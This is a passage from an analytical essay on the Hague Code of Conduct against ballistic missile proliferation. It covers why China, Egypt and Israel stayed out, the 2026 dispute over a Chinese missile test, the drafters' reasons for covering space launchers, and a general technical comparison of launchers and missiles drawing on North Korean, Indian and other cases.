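Outsiders would first suspect that Egypt refused because of Israel, though Egypt's delegate did not mention Israel when he explained his vote. Egypt has long refused to accept new limits on its own weapons while Israel remains outside the NPT, and it has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for that reason. The committee adopted Egypt's yearly resolution for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East on the same day as it voted on the Code. If Egypt had subscribed to the Code, it would have promised restraint and received nothing from Israel in exchange.

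### China's silence

China voted for the resolution in 2004 and then explained why it had not subscribed to the Code. Its delegate said China agreed with the Code's aims and had taken part in the discussions on the draft, but "some of China's concerns were not resolved". He did not say what they were. He promised further exchanges with the subscribing states and asked that the UN's role be "fully utilized".

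*The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) found only one other official statement from the Foreign Ministry, a short text of 2011. It described China's policy as "in line with the principle and purposes" of the Code and again gave no reason for staying out. China also voted for the UN resolutions of 2005 and 2008, then abstained in 2010 and on every later one up to 2020. Its leaders have never explained the change. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it. It may therefore have had more reason to look cooperative in the earlier years, though this is speculation.

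Space launchers play almost no part in China's public reasons for not subscribing. Neither of its two statements on the Code mentions them, although few countries would have more launches to report. Bondaz and colleagues count 39 Chinese space launches in 2020, compared with 44 by the United States and 17 by Russia. China also has a mature launcher industry, so it has less to fear than India or Brazil did from wording that might deter foreign suppliers.

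China does complain about restrictions on civilian technology, but through a separate UN resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses, of which it is the main proponent. The resolution is directed at export controls in general. The General Assembly passed it in 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States, Britain and India insisted on putting it to a vote. By then India had joined the MTCR, whose controls it had criticised in 2002.

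Bondaz and colleagues, writing for the EU-funded project that promotes the Code, offer two motives for China's refusal. The first is secrecy. Chinese officials distinguish between openness about doctrine, meaning when and why China would use nuclear weapons, and openness about numbers. They are fairly willing to discuss doctrine, but China has never published an estimate of its nuclear or missile forces. Its arsenal has been much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and an enemy that doesn't know how many missiles it has cannot be sure of destroying them all. In 2019 China's disarmament ambassador said that transparency required "sufficient mutual trust" between countries.

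This explains part of the refusal, but the Code requires states to disclose little of what China hides, because they need not declare how many missiles they own. China's main objection could be to reporting the number of launches each year, since according to Bondaz and colleagues it tests ballistic missiles very actively and without publicity. Russia, Britain and France have all subscribed, although they are also secretive about their nuclear forces.

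The other suggested motive is a wish to avoid limits. For decades a treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It did not bind China, which built many. Bondaz and colleagues list thirty types and variants of Chinese ballistic missile, several of them still in development in 2021. A government with such plans might well hesitate to promise restraint and, where possible, cuts. Yet India and Russia made that promise and kept adding missiles. Bondaz and colleagues call the Code "ultimately not very restrictive" and think that China has no strong argument for staying out. China's past exports of missile technology may also have discouraged it from subscribing, because subscribing states promise not to help certain foreign programmes.

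The Code may matter little in Beijing. Bondaz and colleagues found almost nothing about it in Chinese academic writing, and China's national database of academic papers had no entry for the term. In one of the few exceptions, a 2013 article, two researchers in Shanghai dismissed the Code as useless because it was not binding and because Brazil and India had not subscribed.

Israel, like China, voted for the resolution in 2004 without subscribing to the Code. At the same meeting its delegate said that arms control in the Middle East should start with "modest confidence-building measures". The delegate said this might eventually lead to a zone free of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction, but only through direct talks between states that recognised one another. The Code is a modest confidence-building measure, but it does not provide for such talks. Israel has never confirmed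 that it has nuclear weapons, and outsiders can reasonably suspect that it does not want to send well over a hundred governments an annual outline of its missile policy. Israel did not raise the peaceful uses of space either.

### Votes since 2004

Support for the Code at the UN has grown well beyond its membership. In December 2020 the General Assembly passed its resolution on the Code by 176 votes to 1, with 10 abstentions. That was the highest number in favour since the first resolution, according to the HCoC Project Team's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code at the 2026 HCoC*. Iran voted against, and China, Pakistan and Syria were among those abstaining. The Code had 143 subscribing states at the time, so at least 33 governments voted in favour without having subscribed. Voting in favour does not oblige a state to report anything, so it is weak evidence of whether that state is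 likely to join.

The next available count, from 2024, was slightly lower. The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved the resolution by 167 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions, and Iran, Indonesia and Brazil explained their votes. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions. Another resolution was due in the session that opened in September 2026, and the European Union had urged all UN members to vote for it.

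### The dispute over China's missile test in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched a long-range missile over the Pacific. It came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited by nonproliferation.eu. China told several governments in advance and temporarily restricted shipping and air traffic around the test area. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed receiving notice but still expressed concern. The United States objected to the short notice and the lack of detail.

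The dispute then moved to the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent negotiating body in Geneva. On 6 August the EU encouraged China to subscribe to the Code in its *Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2026), a speech mostly about other matters. Five days later the United States and 40 other governments delivered their joint statement.

Without naming China, the 41 governments referred to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" that had not followed "the standard practices adopted by most states", and said it was dangerous to test nuclear-capable missiles without enough notice and detail. They asked every country that launches intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles or space launchers to give at least 24 hours' notice, with the four details the Code lists. In the text that Finland's Foreign Ministry reproduces, they also asked for clear warnings to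 pilots and sailors, including about the areas where a missile might land.

They wanted states to join "arrangements" for giving notice and mentioned the Code as one of them, so China could have met the request without subscribing. Indonesia, which had co-sponsored the 2004 amendments, also supported the call.

China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Chijiang, rejected the statement as "political". He said that China had given some notices voluntarily, and that neither this practice nor the Code obliged it to do more. This is consistent with China's general view that confidence-building measures should be voluntary. That view is no reason to stay out of the Code, which is itself voluntary, but it is a sound objection to treating the Code as binding on states that never accepted it.

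Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, made the Chinese case at greater length the next day in its editorial *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?* (2026). The editorial said that the 41 governments were barely a fifth of the UN's members, and that most of them neither test missiles nor live near China's tests. It cited a Trident missile that the US Navy launched off southern California in 2015, which alarmed people who had received only vague warnings. It also cited the damage from American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, although that country had signed the joint statement.

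According to Global Times, Li said that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers. China has built too many types of these missiles for three to be the full total, so he was probably counting only the flights into the open Pacific in 1980, 2024 and 2026.

China was right to say it had broken no commitment and to question the phrase "standard practices". Most states that follow the Code never launch a large rocket, and the Code sets no deadline for giving notice of a launch. The 24-hour figure matches a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on their own long-range missiles. The editorial dismissed such arrangements as serving only those two countries' strategic stability.

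The editorial also cited analysts who saw the longer notice period as a way to probe China's military secrets. This concern has some basis, because a day's warning gives foreign ships and aircraft time to reach the area and record the flight, and a launch from a submarine also reveals roughly where the submarine is. The 41 governments had already said that notice does not "constrain any nation's military development". The United States and Russia have evidently tolerated the loss of secrecy for almost forty years, although they had already collected a great deal of information about each other's missiles by 1988.

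China's own practice makes it harder for it to object to launch notification in itself. Since 2009 it has had an agreement with Russia under which the two countries tell each other about launches of ballistic missiles and space launchers. Much like the Code, the agreement covers both kinds of rocket, and China accepted it without any public complaint about the right to peaceful uses. In August 2026 the 41 governments again asked for the same notice for both. Li's reported remarks and the editorial dealt only with missiles.

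## The drafters' reasons for covering space launchers

Members of the MTCR first tried to separate space launchers from missiles. According to Smith, in *On Thin Ice*, this was one purpose of the proposals at the group's 1999 meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands. Separating them proved so difficult that the proposals came to rely on declarations of launcher policy and more openness about launcher programmes.

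Earlier missile proposals had also raised the problem of space launchers. In December 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range ground-launched missiles, Soviet officials suggested extending the treaty to all countries. Van Diepen reports that the administration of George H. W. Bush rejected the idea, partly because of doubts about how to handle space launchers. A ban would have left a large loophole if it exempted them and ended civilian programmes if it included them. Russia's 1999 plan for a "Global Control System" for missiles also included notice of both missile and space launches, so the idea was not only a Western one.

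### Relabelled tests and mistaken attacks

If the Code had covered only missiles, a government could have avoided its duties by calling a missile test a space launch. Such claims are hard to judge, as North Korea had shown in August 1998 when it fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan and announced that it had put a satellite into orbit. Nobody else detected the satellite, though US officials concluded that North Korea had probably tried to launch one and failed. The flight also gave North Korean engineers the practice with a multi-stage rocket that they would need for a long-range missile.

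If the Code had covered only missiles, North Korea could have subscribed, made the same launch without notice and denied breaking any promise. Other governments would then have had to prove what the rocket was for. Subscribing states are expected to give the same notice for missiles and space launchers, so nobody has to settle that question first. This is the best reason for naming launchers, and it does not depend on assuming that a particular space programme is a sham.

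The drafters' reason for covering space launchers justifies the rules on launch notices and yearly declarations better than it justifies the rest of the Code. The promise of restraint covers only missiles, so a government can still avoid it by calling its missile a launcher. The drafters tried to compensate by stating that launcher programmes should not conceal missile programmes and by calling for vigilance over foreign launchers.

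The sponsors' other argument was that a country might mistake an unannounced space launch for an attack. The best-known scare of this kind came in January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert went to President Yeltsin before they saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

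The incident supports the case for giving notice of civilian launches, but it shows that notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. The Code might not have applied, since Ahlström finds it unclear whether it covers research rockets that do not reach orbit.

The drafters had planned to copy the notification rules almost entirely from an agreement that the United States and Russia signed in December 2000, but they wrote a more general clause when that agreement was delayed. The US government said in 2002 that it would base its notices under the Code on the same agreement, which still had not taken effect years later, and this helps explain why American notices came so late. Gormley, a missile specialist writing in 2009, complained that Russia had not sent the notices it had promised either. The Code therefore did little about launches by the two countries with the most nuclear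 weapons on alert for most of its first decade.

That failure to carry out the Code does not justify leaving launchers out of it. The risk of mistaking a space launch for a missile launch may even have grown since. Barré and Maitre point out that companies now build small launchers in series and that preparations for a space launch increasingly resemble those for a missile. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) proposed a separate notification agreement among the United States, Russia and China, under the heading "Preventing the Spark".

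### Japan's test for civilian launchers

Japan, which the North Korean rocket had flown over, wanted to judge a space programme partly by its government's record on weapons of mass destruction. In a submission of April 2002, printed in the United Nations' *Missiles* (2002), Japan demanded that countries building launchers fully comply with the treaties on such weapons. It also expected them to comply with the space treaties and to ensure that their space activities did not hide missile work. It suggested that measures to verify this "may be worth considering".

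The reasoning is sound, within limits. If other governments cannot tell from the rocket itself whether a programme is civilian, they have to check something else, most obviously the warhead. A launcher is far less alarming in a country that has no nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Japan's test does not require any country to give up a launcher, and a poor country can pass it as easily as a rich one.

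The test of "full compliance" with the NPT is ambiguous. India had never joined the treaty, so it was not violating it, but Japan presumably meant that countries should join as well as comply. The five recognised nuclear powers could pass the test while keeping nuclear missiles, because the NPT allows their weapons for the time being. Japan had its own large launchers but no nuclear weapons, so the test did not restrict it.

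The Code reflects only part of Japan's thinking. It says that full compliance with arms control norms helps build confidence, but its call for vigilance makes no exception for compliant countries such as Brazil, which had joined the NPT in 1998.

On missiles, by contrast, the Code is lenient towards countries outside the NPT. Ahlström notes that the ban on assisting missile programmes applies only where a country's weapons of mass destruction break its treaty obligations. Read literally, it does not forbid help for the missiles of India, Israel or Pakistan, which he attributes to a wish to let those countries subscribe. The Code therefore warns specifically about helping a country such as Brazil with a satellite launcher but has only a general promise to curb proliferation when it comes to helping India with a missile, a difference that Japan's argument cannot justify.

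### Van Diepen's four aims

Van Diepen ran the State Department's missile proliferation office while the Code was being written. His account is an insider's defence, published in an EU-funded series that promotes the Code, but it is unusually frank about what the drafters wanted. He says the most active drafters had four aims.

The drafters wanted a text that every country could carry out, whether or not it had missiles. A ban was unachievable, and endorsing missiles would encourage other countries to get them, so the drafters settled on a promise of "restraint". They also asked for declarations about policies instead of programmes, so that even a country without rockets had something to declare. Many governments could accept the text because it was vague. At the Code's launch, the United States said it did not read the promise as limiting anything its national security required.

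The drafters also wanted to avoid helping missile programmes that worried them, or making those programmes look respectable. Of their aims, this one affected launchers most directly, since a country that could not openly buy missile parts might get similar ones for a space programme. The same fear led the drafters to remove the offer of rewards. According to Smith, Japan was among the governments that insisted on the clause stating that openness does not justify a programme. Ahlström finds the logic of that clause "debatable", because no general rule makes having missiles unjustified. The clause is even odder for space launchers, which international law plainly allows.

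The third aim was to protect the MTCR and national export controls, which the drafters thought were doing more than anything else to slow the spread of missiles. This gave them a reason to avoid any promise about launcher technology, since a buyer could have quoted it against the MTCR's limits on launchers. Israel, which applied the MTCR's rules without being a member, made a similar point to the UN in 2002, asking that new initiatives not weaken the regime's export restraints.

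Finally, the drafters wanted a definite result soon. That ruled out a treaty, which would have needed formal verification and then ratification in each country. Ahlström says that the drafters also left out cruise missiles for fear of delay, and avoided precisely defining the rockets covered because that would have led to long technical arguments.

### Why the drafters avoided the UN

The MTCR was an awkward place to write a text for the whole world. Its members worried that their reputation for discrimination would put other states off or, as Ahlström puts it, that people would confuse the "message" with the "messenger". But it had the necessary technical experts and, according to Van Diepen, a useful mix of countries: the United States and Russia with their large arsenals, campaigners for disarmament such as Ireland and New Zealand, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa from the developing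 world.

The sponsors had recent reasons to distrust a wider negotiation. During the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, finished in 1992, some governments tried to weaken or abolish export controls. They tried harder in the later talks on a protocol to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on germ weapons. Both times they targeted the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries that controls exports of chemical and biological goods, roughly as the MTCR does for rockets. Critics argued that the group broke a promise in the biological convention to share materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

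The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, after more than six years of talks. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, attacked other countries' efforts to use the talks against export controls, according to the Arms Control Association. The MTCR finished its draft of the Code two months after the rejection.

The danger may have been smaller than US officials thought. The attempts to outlaw supplier groups failed in both negotiations, and the Australia Group still exists. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003) reported that Congress's audit office also disagreed with officials about the threat to export controls. Still, a missile treaty would probably have faced a harder fight, given Brazil's call for "unimpeded transfer" of space technology.

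The sponsors' complaint that the UN was slow was better founded. A Danish official told Kerr that the EU had decided to work outside the UN for that reason. The first UN expert panel on missiles published its report in July 2002, and South Africa told the First Committee that the panel's members "couldn't even agree on what the nature of the problem was".

MTCR members wanted to avoid a similar deadlock in the next stage, and feared that one outside state might take the draft "hostage". They therefore decided that any amendment would need consensus and that the Code would open on a fixed date. In most arms control talks a single objector can stop the whole text, but under these rules it could only block changes, and the original draft would go ahead.

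The Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position on the fight against ballistic missile proliferation* (2001) cited the need to strengthen international norms against weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. The EU wanted the Code in place by the end of 2002. According to Ahlström, the document's only assurance to governments that preferred the UN was that the finished Code "could be of interest" to the UN.

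### Bolton and Speier on the absent states

The Code opened on time in November 2002, without most of the states whose missiles had prompted it. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the conference that Washington was "not concerned" about them. In his speech, which the State Department published as *International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, he argued that governments too often sign agreements in public and break them in secret. He named Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Cuba as countries working on biological weapons, and said it was better to know which states were really prepared to live by the Code.

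Libya, however, had just subscribed to the Code. If Bolton was right about its biological weapons, subscribing was poor evidence of honesty. The Code is voluntary and has no inspections, so a government that intends to cheat has little to lose by joining.

Richard Speier, a former Pentagon official, told Kerr that the absence of the states causing most concern was a sign of the Code's weakness, but he did not want to make the text more attractive to India or Brazil. He regarded space launchers and missiles as "interchangeable" and complained that the Code was less strict about launchers than the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). He expected countries to "venue shop" for the weakest rules.

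Speier was right that the absences mattered, especially for launch notices. A notice from Iran or China would help a neighbour's radar crew regardless of the sender's views on restraint. The European sponsors were also more worried than Bolton about the absences. The Dutch foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, admitted that "we miss several important countries of concern". He thought those countries saw little to gain from transparency, according to Dawn's *Missile code of conduct signed* (2002).

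### Speed, control and ownership

The drafters got the quick result they wanted. The Code took three years from the Noordwijk meeting to its launch, and almost 60 countries outside the MTCR joined within weeks. Van Diepen says the method worked so well that governments used it again in 2003 for the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods.

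The sponsors gave outsiders little reason to regard the text as their own. Many non-members sent only general comments on the first draft because they did not know what kind of negotiation would follow, and the meetings in Paris and Madrid never became formal negotiations. According to Smith, the question after Madrid was who would accept the text, not how to change it, since Washington had said it would reject any substantial alteration. China asked for the transparency measures to be voluntary, one of its few known specific requests. The Danish official told Kerr that the sponsors refused because this would have "watered down the code".

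A slower and more open negotiation might not have won over the absent states, though Ahlström does not settle the question. Brazil belonged to the MTCR throughout the drafting, when the group was agreeing its texts by consensus, and still stayed out of the Code. India later accepted wording it had not been able to change. Taking part in the drafting would not have removed the rival arsenals that made Iran and Pakistan want missiles.

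But the sponsors' method also made the launcher clauses hard to change. Only subscribing states take part in decisions on amendments, so a government that objects to those clauses must accept them before it can vote to change them.

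## How readily a space launcher becomes a missile

Engineers largely agree with Speier that the parts of launchers and missiles are interchangeable, but a complete satellite launcher makes a poor missile. Many missiles have been converted into launchers, but no government is confirmed to have turned a complete launcher into a deployed intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 km. India came closest when it built a shorter-range missile on the first stage of a launcher.

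### Which parts carry over

In *Prelude to an ICBM?*, an article about North Korea's first successful satellite launch, in December 2012, Elleman, who had spent twenty years developing missiles at Lockheed Martin, lists what space launchers and ballistic missiles have in common. Both have powerful engines, light but strong airframes, a mechanism for releasing the payload, and inertial guidance, which works out the rocket's position from its own acceleration. The skills overlap as well. The Wisconsin Project's *The Link Between Space Launch and Missile Technology* lists what India learned from the West about building launchers, from making propellant to working out why a test failed, and calls this knowledge "identical to the knowledge needed for building a missile".

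Staging is a good example. A long-range rocket has to drop its empty first stage and light the next one cleanly at high speed, which is hard. According to 38 North's *Satellites, Warheads and Rockets* (2015), North Korea finally mastered this with its Unha launchers. Its engineers also learned from those rockets how to run several engines side by side and build with light aluminium alloys instead of steel.

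First-stage engines can power either a space launcher or a missile. North Korea's Unha-2 launcher of 2009 apparently had four engines from the Nodong, a missile that can reach Japan. Wright (2019), in *North Korea's Missile Program*, describes the Nodong engine as a scaled-up version of the Soviet Scud's.

Upper stages are harder to swap between launchers and missiles. A missile does best with engines that burn hard and stop early, because while it climbs, part of the thrust only holds up its weight. A launcher's upper stages can push more gently for longer, since by then the rocket is flying almost level. The engines of a typical liquid-fuelled ICBM burn for about 300 seconds, while those of the North Korean Unha-3 that flew in 2012 burned for nearly twice as long (Wright 2016, *North Korea is Launching a Rocket Soon*). In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Unha-3*, German rocket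 analysts Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker estimate that a different second-stage engine would have added 1,000 km or more to the rocket's range as a missile. They take the weak engines as evidence that North Korea designed the rocket to launch satellites.

Launchers can use less accurate guidance than missiles because a satellite can correct its orbit with its own small engine, while most warheads fall unguided. Chow (1993), in *Emerging National Space Launch Programs*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, warns that this difference offers little reassurance. A Scud fired at a target 300 km away typically missed by about a kilometre, so launcher guidance too inaccurate to be useful to an American missile designer could still improve a poorer country's missiles.

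Space launchers and missiles differ more in how long they can stand ready. A missile may have to wait for years and then fire within minutes, which is possible with solid fuel or with liquids that can be stored at ordinary temperatures, but not with liquid oxygen or liquid hydrogen, which boil away. The Space Review's *A space launch vehicle by any other name…* therefore treats solid or storable fuel as a sign of a possible weapon, though there are exceptions both ways. India's first space launcher burned solid fuel, and the first Soviet ICBM burned kerosene with liquid oxygen.

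North Korean crews took about two weeks to assemble, check and fuel the Unha-3 in December 2012 and could wait for better weather, but soldiers in a war could not work that way. The rocket also weighed around 90 tonnes, too much to move around on a truck, so a military version would have to stand on a known launch pad or in a silo. Elleman points out that any silo in North Korea would be less than 200 km from the coast and open to attack. Chow counters such arguments by saying that a missile at a fixed site can still threaten other countries if its owner means to fire first.

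A warhead also has to survive re-entry. A missile with a range of 1,000 km re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 3 km/s, and one with a range of 10,000 km at more than 7 km/s, with nearly six times as much energy per kilogram. Most of that energy turns into heat, so the warhead needs a heat-shielded shell called a re-entry vehicle. Engineers have to test this vehicle at full speed, which an ordinary satellite launch doesn't let them do. 38 North suggests that a government could disguise such a test as a failed satellite launch by replacing the satellite with a shielded capsule, deliberately cutting the last burn short and collecting data as the capsule fell into the sea. A recovery ship waiting nearby would be a sign that the failure was planned.

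### A worked example

To hit a target 10,000 km away with the least energy, a missile must be travelling at about 7.2 km/s when its engines stop, at a little over 20 degrees above the horizontal. A satellite in low orbit travels horizontally at about 7.8 km/s. Any rocket that can reach orbit is therefore fast enough to reach any target on Earth. The speeds differ by only 8%, but that difference greatly affects how much the rocket can carry.

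The rocket equation gives the mass that remains when the fuel has gone:

mass at burnout = mass at launch × e^(−v/c)

Here v is the speed gained, c is the exhaust speed and e is about 2.718. An exhaust speed of 2.94 km/s is reasonable for ordinary liquid fuels. At burnout, a 100-tonne rocket would then have 8.6 tonnes left on the missile flight and 7.0 tonnes on the flight to orbit, so the missile would have about 23% more mass.

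The gain in payload is larger, because much of the mass at burnout is empty tanks and engines. If the tanks and engines weigh 6 tonnes in both cases, the missile can carry 2.6 tonnes and the launcher only 1.0 tonne. Real rockets drop stages on the way up, so these figures are only illustrative, but the empty weight of the last stage has the same effect. Wright (2009), in *An Analysis of North Korea's Unha-2 Launch Vehicle*, estimated that the Unha-2 could put about 100 kg into orbit or carry 500 kg roughly 9,000 km. Schiller and Schmucker calculated that the Unha-3 could put a little over 100 kg into orbit or carry 700 kg about 8,000 km.

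The example leaves out several factors. Gravity and air resistance reduce either rocket's speed by well over 1 km/s on the way up, and the launcher must also lift its satellite to the height of the orbit. The Earth's rotation adds almost 0.5 km/s to a rocket launched eastward from the equator, but it hardly helps one aimed over the North Pole. The missile's payload includes its heat shield, so the warhead itself weighs less than the figure given. A launcher's frame may also need strengthening to carry a load several times heavier than it was designed for. A low-thrust upper stage, like the one on the Unha-3, also reduces the missile's advantage.

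Analysts who knew all this still disagreed about the Unha-3. 38 North thought a military version might carry 800 kg to Washington, DC, some 11,000 km away, well above Schiller and Schmucker's estimate. Wright thought it could take a 1,000 kg warhead to Alaska and possibly Hawaii, or 500 kg to much of the continental United States. Elleman, the most sceptical, gave a missile made from the first two stages a range of 5,000 to 6,000 km and said it would need a new, more powerful third stage to reach the continental United States. Differences of this size are not surprising, since they were all working from photographs, flight data and wreckage that South Korea had recovered from the sea.

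### Missiles that became launchers

The Soviet Union began developing the R-7 as a missile in 1954 and used a handful of prototypes from the test programme to launch satellites and lunar probes, starting with Sputnik. The R-7 was a bad weapon because it weighed more than 270 tonnes, and by Elleman's count the Soviet Union never deployed more than six. But its descendants had flown over 1,800 space missions by 2013. According to 38 North, the first 96 Soviet satellite launches all used modified ICBMs.

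The United States also turned its Atlas and Titan ICBMs into families of launchers, and developed the shorter-range Thor missile into the Delta rockets. After the Cold War, Russia sold satellite launches on converted SS-18 missiles under the name Dnepr. Converting a missile is attractive because the armed forces have already paid for the design and most of the test flights. American engineers designed Vanguard in the 1950s purely to launch satellites, and it never became a missile.

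China's record is less clear-cut. Its first ICBM, the DF-5, flew in 1971 and 1973 and not again until 1979. In between, China launched the CZ-2, a satellite launcher with the same booster, four times. Elleman, who generally plays down the military value of space launches, accepts that these flights probably helped to solve the missile's problems. He also notes that China's earlier DF-4 missile, which shared its first stage with the CZ-1 launcher, was not ready for combat until 1980, ten years and two further rounds of missile tests after the CZ-1 put China's first satellite into orbit. In both cases China developed the missile and the launcher side by side, so neither missile was a converted launcher.

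### India's SLV-3 and the Agni missile

In 1980 India put a small satellite into orbit with the SLV-3, a rocket with four solid-fuel stages. Nine years later it tested the Agni missile. Chow says Indian and foreign sources reported that the two rockets had identical first stages, and he gives the Agni a range of 2,500 km. An analysis from the Washington Institute, a think tank, traces the Agni further back, to the design of the Scout, an American space launcher.

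India kept only the first stage of the SLV-3 for the Agni it tested in 1989. It replaced the three upper stages with a liquid-fuelled one from its Prithvi missile and had to develop a re-entry vehicle. The 1989 model never entered service, but the Agni-II, which did, has a first stage derived from the same launcher. This is the best evidence for Speier's view, because a motor that India developed for a civilian rocket ended up in a deployed nuclear missile. India took most of a decade to get from the satellite launch to the first Agni test.

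In *U.S. Space Aid to India*, Speier warned that American plans for closer space ties with India could help it build an ICBM that might one day threaten the United States. In *India's ICBM*, Speier (2006) compared the plans with earlier transfers of space technology to China that Washington had come to regret. A year later, Indian missile managers offered to develop an ICBM, according to the Arms Control Association's *Tests, Arrests Draw Attention to Indian Missiles*.

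In 2012 India tested the Agni-V, which can fly more than 5,000 km. Speier was therefore right about India's ambitions, but there is little public evidence that American space aid was decisive. The Agni-V uses large solid-fuel motors that India developed for missiles, and India has not turned the PSLV, the launcher that had worried the CIA, into a missile.

### Israel and South Africa

Israel is the hardest case to judge because it does not discuss its Jericho missiles. It first launched a satellite in 1988 on the Shavit, which outsiders generally believe it derived from its Jericho II missile. Sheldon (2024), in *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes*, names Israel and Iran as countries that have pursued longer-range missiles under the guise of building launchers. Some reports suggest that Israel's newest missile, the Jericho III, owes much to the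 Shavit. If so, that might be an exception to the general record.

South Africa developed a launcher in the 1980s with Israeli help, and Chow's survey of missile programmes lists it alongside the Jericho II. After giving up its nuclear weapons, South Africa presented the rocket as a commercial venture, and in June 1992 it was reportedly planning to launch satellites within three years. Its engineers had hardly needed to change the rocket for this new official purpose, which helps explain why the United States wanted the whole programme closed. South Africa dropped the project in 1993, under American pressure, and joined the MTCR in 1995. Neither the launcher nor a missile version entered service. Barré and Maitre still list South Africa among the countries that could acquire a launcher in the coming decades.

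Michael Elleman and Mark Fitzpatrick state in *No, Iran Does Not Have an ICBM Program* (War on the Rocks) that no country has converted a satellite launcher into a long-range missile. That seems correct, though Israel's case is uncertain. But the sample is small. Barré and Maitre counted only 13 countries and other actors with their own access to space in 2021, and most of those that wanted long-range missiles had built them first. The record suggests that conversion is unattractive to a government with other options, but it can't show what a government without those options would do.

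### North Korea's launchers and its ICBMs

Outsiders expected North Korea, more than any other country, to convert a space launcher into a missile. CSIS's *The History and Evolution of North Korea’s Space Capabilities* counts ten attempted North Korean satellite launches since 1998. For much of that time, other governments regarded the launches as a cover for developing an ICBM. North Korea put its first reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023.

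Schiller and Schmucker argued in 2013 that these governments had started from an assumption about North Korea's intentions and interpreted the rocket to fit it. They proposed studying the rocket first. They found that North Korea had flown single prototypes every few years for about two decades, and thought a serious missile programme would look different.

The ICBMs that North Korea tested in 2017 were new, road-mobile designs. Elleman and Fitzpatrick say that the Hwasong-12, -14 and -15 missiles use different technologies and hardware from the Unha, except that the second stage of the Hwasong-14 may share its basic design with the Unha's third stage. They add that years of American pressure against satellite launches did nothing to prevent these missiles.

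North Korea still learned from its space launchers. In 2015, before any of the new missiles had flown, 38 North predicted that a North Korean ICBM would draw heavily on skills gained from the Unha but use few of its parts. This seems the fairest reading, since North Korea had practised staging and clustering engines on a rocket it could describe as peaceful. By 2015, however, it had learned most of what it could from the Unha, and 38 North thought further satellite launches would do very little to improve its missiles. Since 2017 North Korea has tested its ICBMs openly and has had no reason to disguise them.

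### How much warning other countries would get

Elleman estimates that a proven launcher would still need half a dozen or more test flights as a missile before it was ready for combat. Wright says that American satellites and radars can detect rocket tests almost anywhere in the world and quickly distinguish a missile's path from a launcher's. If both are right, a government with a launcher is still some years from having a weapon, and other countries would see the tests.

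Chow was less confident. Iraq first flew its Al-Husayn missile in August 1987, and about seven months later it began firing the first of 189 at Iran. Western intelligence agencies had dismissed an earlier Iraqi claim to have tested such a missile as propaganda. The Al-Husayn is a limited example, though, because it was a modified Scud with a range of about 600 km and so was a working missile from the start. For ranges well above 1,000 km, Chow thought converting a launcher into a missile could take two to five years, mainly because of re-entry and flight tests.

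Elleman and Chow largely agree about the engineering but draw opposite conclusions. Elleman wanted governments to condemn North Korea's satellite launches but threaten sanctions only over nuclear and missile tests. Chow thought that even a five-year delay would not justify helping with a launcher, because the help would pass on missile-building knowledge that export controls otherwise blocked.

Chow also considered whether inspections could solve the problem, as they partly do for civilian nuclear power. Inspectors would track launcher parts and factories, and the country would promise not to test missiles beyond an agreed range, such as 300 km. He accepted that inspectors could probably stop anyone from diverting the parts, but they could not stop engineers from applying what they had learned to the shorter-range missiles the deal allowed. A country could even test a complete long-range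 rocket by firing it almost straight up, so that it came down within 300 km. He noted that the NPT's drafters had faced a similar problem with nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and had banned them.

Sheldon thinks that launchers and missiles have become largely different since then, except in Iran and North Korea. Companies now compete on reusable boosters and on placing several satellites precisely in different orbits, which are of little use to a missile designer. Small launchers are becoming more like missiles, if Barré and Maitre are right about how firms now build and prepare them. Both views can be true, because a large reusable booster that burns liquid oxygen is less like a missile than the Unha was, while a small solid-fuel launcher on a truck is more like one.

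SIPRI (2024) points out that more firms, universities and research institutes now have the knowledge to build rockets, which gives missile programmes more potential sources of it. A government might therefore get help with missiles from the commercial space industry without having a launcher of its own.

### Whether a small national launcher pays

Chow also examined whether countries such as Brazil and India would make money from launchers. Both could complain that export controls kept them out of a profitable business, but that complaint would be much weaker if the business was not profitable. He did the calculation for Brazil, where he had the best data. He generously assumed that Brazil would win about four commercial launches a year with small rockets, which he defined as those lifting up to 2.7 tonnes to low orbit, and two with larger ones, and that customers would trust its rockets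 as much as anyone else's.

| Brazilian programme | Estimated result, in 1992 dollars |
|---|---|
| Small launchers only | Loss of $50 million |
| Small and large launchers, with foreign technology | Loss of $250 million |
| Small and large launchers, without foreign technology | Loss of $850 million |
| All launchers plus missile sales, with foreign technology | Profit of $70 million |
| All launchers plus missile sales, without foreign technology | Loss of $350 million |
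| Small launchers plus missile sales | Profit of up to $250 million |

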